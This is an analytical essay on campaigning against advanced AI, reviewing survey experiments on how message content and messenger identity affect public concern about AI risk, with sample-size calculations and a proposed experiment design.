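Campaigners against superintelligence are radical mainly in what they demand. ControlAI campaigns for a prohibition with websites and sponsored videos, and the people in Ottawa held a rally. Americans rated marches and rallies among the most appropriate of 16 climate protest tactics, according to PsyPost's *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets*. If the climate results apply, demanding a ban in this way will do little to make a milder proposal look reasonable. People who defend extreme demands as a way of making room for moderate ones are relying on the part of the theory that neither of Simpson's experiments supported.

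Simpson and colleagues warn that the benefit moderates get from radicals may shrink, or even turn into harm, when opponents persuade the public that the two are one group. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and a blog account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack. But Chris Lehane, a senior OpenAI executive, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", a word that can cover everyone from the attacker to Yoshua Bengio.

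The moderates in the climate studies were campaign groups. On AI, some of the most prominent people asking for moderate measures run the companies, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has called for pacing frontier AI development. If protesters blockaded Anthropic and made his proposals look sensible, they would partly benefit the company they were trying to stop.

This may not happen, because the effect in the experiments depended on people identifying with the moderates, and few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. Many people would also see Anthropic as the target of a protest outside its offices, rather than as the protesters' milder ally. University researchers and independent non-profits are better placed to gain from the contrast, but only if the public can tell them apart from the protesters and the companies. Shared donors, former colleagues and joint open letters make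 that harder.

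## Experiments on AI warnings and the people who give them

ControlAI can count how many people watched a sponsored video, but not how many would have believed the same script from somebody else. Only a source experiment, in which people get the same message from different speakers, can measure that, and researchers have run very few on AI. A short search found none in which people read the same AI warning attributed to a chief executive, a former employee, a cleric or a politician, though one may exist. The closest are two experiments on milder questions about AI. In most other studies, researchers varied the content of the warning without specifying a speaker, or compared real videos and articles that differed in many ways at once.

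### A scientist or a news article

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read a short text with either good news about AI and the environment (it could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050) or bad news (adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland). Half the texts attributed the claim to a scientist or scientific study, and half to a news article.

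Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to +100. The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups' averages were from that.

| Text | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from good news to bad changed the average rating by about 50 points, while switching the source changed it by at most 2. The source made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, whether people preferred a fridge with AI in it, and with so many outcomes that could easily be chance. One sentence in the discussion states that the source generally did make a difference, but this contradicts the results and the abstract, so the sentence is probably missing a "not".

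The scientist may have had a small advantage in raising support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, the outcome campaigners would care about most. Bad news from a scientist raised support by 7.6 points on a 200-point scale. The two bad-news versions raised it by 5.4 points when pooled, so the news version presumably raised it by only about 3.3. The difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant.

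The experiment probably understates how much messengers can matter. A news article about research still reports what scientists found, so readers of both versions could assume the numbers came from scientists. Neither source had a name, an employer or anything obvious to gain. A lab leader and a researcher who has resigned differ much more than these two sources did. But Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment on household heating in which the messengers differed in both knowledge and trustworthiness, and again the content of the message mattered and the messenger didn't.

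The bad news about electricity also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, although the text did not cover humanity's future. Good news had no comparable effect. A messenger who warns about one harm may therefore make people more pessimistic about AI in general.

### Experts who complain about AI

In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 102 students in China a set of 24 invented posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Every post was a complaint about AI. Half came from accounts that looked expert, and each half included both emotional and calmer posts.

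On a seven-point scale, students rated AI as slightly more useful after complaints from experts (4.77) than from non-experts (4.58). They also rated it more useful after emotional complaints than after calm ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people distrust experts online and react against what they say. If that were generally true, warnings from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton would be counterproductive.

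There are several reasons to doubt it. Each invented account seems to have had its own posts, so the experts and non-experts weren't giving the same message, and the 0.19-point difference may come from what they wrote. The experiment had no group that read favourable posts or no posts at all, so it can't show that a complaint made anyone keener on AI, only that some complaints left people with a higher opinion of AI than others did. The pool of experts also mixed AI executives, scientists and people who recommend AI products, and a complaint means something different from each of them. Finally, people can think AI is both extremely useful and dangerous, as most lab leaders who warn about it do.

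The students' anxiety is more relevant, because the questions measuring it included whether AI might harm humans in pursuit of a goal. Calm posts caused less anxiety when experts wrote them, while emotional posts caused about the same amount whoever wrote them. So expertise didn't make these students more anxious with either kind of post, but we can't infer much about other people from 102 students in one laboratory.

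### Changing the message and leaving the speaker alone

Experiments on the wording of AI warnings are larger and more common than experiments on who gives them. They can't show who should give a warning, but they show how much effect reading a warning once can have, which is the baseline that naming a messenger would have to improve on. They include the experiments on consensus messages and on whether extinction warnings distract people.

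In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either one of three invented political statements about AI and automation or no statement. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted growth and promised to promote the technology, and the balanced one combined elements of both. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

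People who already thought well of these technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people who thought badly of them responded more to the optimistic one. The statements therefore brought opinions closer together, unlike the party cues on climate. But each statement combined a forecast with a promise, so it is impossible to tell whether participants were responding to the forecast or the promise.

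Battiston and colleagues also measured whether people acted on what they said. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3% of participants signed one on the website Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points. An experiment on messengers that measures only willingness to sign could easily overstate how much people will do.

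Advocates of AI safety have run their own tests. One was by Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI risk. They wrote 18 messages on six themes. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

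This method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them persuades. If all 18 had made people more worried, one theme would still have come last. The study had no control group and didn't compare people's beliefs before and after. Each theme also had only three messages. An odd one about an AI therapist greatly lowered the mental-health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about average. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom saw them as a reason for political action, so the most compelling theme may not be the one that leads people to act.

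The style of a warning seems to matter less than its subject. Emily Bender and other critics object to describing AI systems as thinking or deciding, because such language may make the systems seem more capable than they are. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without this language. The language made little or no difference to most of their answers.

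Another 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a change in views than no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for views on whether humans might lose control of AI.

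The finding on safety testing is weaker than a factor of 37 suggests. The safety-testing questions, unlike the one about society, were different before and after the reading. Everyone got them in the same order, so the later questions may simply have prompted more doubt. Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the 718 people who read neutral articles would have removed the problem, because both groups answered the same questions.

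Describing an individual victim may make a warning slightly more effective. Tabi Ward led a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Each person read about one danger, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons designed with AI, presented through either a single victim or statistics. Both versions raised concern, but those with a victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the study's scale, a statistically significant but small difference. The most compelling story was about a nerve agent and took place in the future, so a victim doesn't have to be real to hold a reader's attention. But the victims were characters in the stories, not the people giving the warning.

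The last of these studies, Kim's *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (2025), is about climate change. Kim assigned 1,435 people either to a control group or to read articles about the effects of climate change on Miami. Some articles relied on the authority of experts, while others explained in detail how scientists had reached their conclusions. Readers accepted the message more when they could see how the scientists worked, mainly because they felt less pressure to agree, but they didn't support climate policies any more than other readers did. Kim told some readers that a person had written the article and others that an AI had, and this had no direct effect on persuasion.

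A messenger the audience distrusts might therefore benefit from explaining the evidence instead of asking for trust. This would be easier for the break-ins of 2026, which outsiders have investigated, than for extinction. Kim uses "testimonial" to describe articles whose statements rest on expert authority, so her results don't show how people respond to someone like Jacob Coxon, who describes what he saw at work.

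### Real videos and articles

In early 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested ten real media items on 50 people each, all American or Dutch. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) lists the items, which included a "last warning" from Elon Musk, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking and several newspaper articles. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

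Some items seem to have had more effect than others. The share of people who ranked AI higher among possible causes of extinction, or mentioned it for the first time, ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten items. If all ten had worked equally well, chance would typically have produced a gap of about 21 points between the best and the worst, rather than the actual 38.

The data can't show whether the speakers made some items more effective than others, because the items also differed in script, length and format. Videos, for example, raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. In the comments on Otto's summary, one reader suggested that the CNN clip had done especially well because people see Hawking as a genius and not as a political figure. Another replied that most of the clip is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, and that an article mostly about Hawking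 had not done especially well.

The media tests had no control group, and neither did the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The media tests also predate Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, so their participants had heard far fewer warnings than people have now.

In a pilot study, Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, randomly assigned 100 Americans to read one of four short texts. One reported that experts were worried, one explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned. But Wilson asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages polite agreement, and 20 of the 100 were friends and family.

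The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average score and the text about literal goals the lowest, though the differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance. Wilson also reports a "medium" effect size for concern and interprets it as a moderate impact. But that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it doesn't show how much any of them changed people's minds.

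### How many people a comparison takes

A study with too few people will usually miss a small difference between messengers, so a result of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that there is none. Researchers normally aim for 80% power, which is a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of the expected size if it exists. They also accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

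A difference of 0.1 standard deviations is a reasonable target. It would move an audience split 50–50 to about 54–46. In the large 2019 American study of climate consensus messages, the whole effect of the message on worry was 0.11. Changing who gives a warning is likely to have a smaller effect than the warning itself.

To meet the 5% threshold with 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the threshold and 0.84 for the power. With *n* people per messenger, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. For a true difference of 0.1 standard deviations, solving 0.1 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,570 people per messenger.

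The table applies the same formula in reverse to some of the experiments above. Group sizes are approximate where participants were divided roughly equally.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest difference it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues: optimistic or pessimistic statement | 2,700 | 0.08 |
| Ward's study: one victim or statistics | 900 | 0.13 |
| Brodeur and colleagues: scientist or news article, good and bad news combined | 860 | 0.14 |
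| Otto: one media item or another | 50 | 0.56 |
| Wilson: one text or another | 25 | 0.79 |

Brodeur and colleagues would therefore probably have noticed if scientists had been much more persuasive than news articles, but could have missed a difference of 0.1. The last two studies could detect only differences far larger than a change of messenger is likely to produce.

Finding out whether a messenger works better on one party than on the other takes many more people than comparing two messengers overall. Suppose a survey is half Democrats and half Republicans, and the researcher wants to know whether the gap between two messengers is 0.1 larger among Republicans. Each party's gap is estimated from only half the sample, and the researcher has to subtract one uncertain estimate from the other. Together these double the standard error, so the survey needs four times as many people to be as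 precise, or about 6,300 per messenger and 12,600 for two. If the difference between parties is 0.2, as it well might be for a famous politician, 1,570 per messenger is enough.

Asking people's opinions before the experiment saves a lot of money. If their earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, which is plausible for political attitudes, researchers can use the earlier answers to remove about half the random variation. The required sample sizes then fall to about 800 and 3,200 people per messenger. The earlier questions should come at least a week ahead, mixed in with other subjects, so that people are less likely to guess the purpose or repeat their old answers to stay consistent.

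### A test of who should warn

A good experiment could use one invented AI researcher who warns about losing control of AI, and change one fact about him at a time. Each of four groups would learn that he works at a leading AI company, has resigned from it and given up his shares, is its chief executive, or is a university professor who has never worked for a company. A fifth group would read the warning with no name, and a sixth would be the control group.

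| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Unnamed warning and no warning | The effect of the warning itself |
| Former employee and current employee | Whether giving up a job and shares makes a warning more persuasive |
| Chief executive and current employee | The effect of running the company |
| Professor and current employee | The effect of being independent of the industry |

With 3,200 people in each of the six groups, the test would need 19,200 people. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 people on Prolific, or about $1.57 each, so the whole sample would cost about $30,000 at that price. The real cost would be higher, because the survey would be longer and the sample would need equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Another commenter on Otto's summary warned that 74% of Prolific's participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Even at several times the price, the test would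 cost less than the $100,000 a month that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on creators.

The researchers should write at least three warnings and pair each with every messenger. Otherwise, a result might depend on one text that happens to suit a professor better than a chief executive. They should also choose one main outcome before they start, such as how likely people think it is that humans will lose control of AI, so that they can't pick a lucky result later. With four planned comparisons, it would be wise to lower the significance threshold from 5% to 1.25%. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations would then take about 2,230 people per group even without the earlier questions, which is still well within the design.

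All participants should also rate the researcher's expertise and trustworthiness, because giving up the shares might make the former employee seem more honest than the current one without making him more persuasive.

The survey should end with a link to a real petition. If 3% of people normally sign, as in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, detecting a rise to 4% takes about 5,300 people per messenger. The six-group design would be too small to detect that rise, but a larger follow-up with only the two most interesting messengers could. The researchers should also contact everyone again after four weeks, because at Yale the gap between trusted and distrusted sources had disappeared by then.

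Experiments with invented messengers can't show how the public responds to Sam Altman or Geoffrey Hinton, and attributing made-up quotes to them would be dishonest. Researchers can instead use the 2023 extinction statement, a single sentence that Altman, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei all signed. They can truthfully tell one group that Altman signed it and another that Hinton did, which keeps the wording the same while the messenger changes. The sentence is too short to persuade many people by itself.

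People choose whom to listen to, so the researchers could also show some participants a list of headlines, each naming the person who gives the warning, and let them choose what to read.
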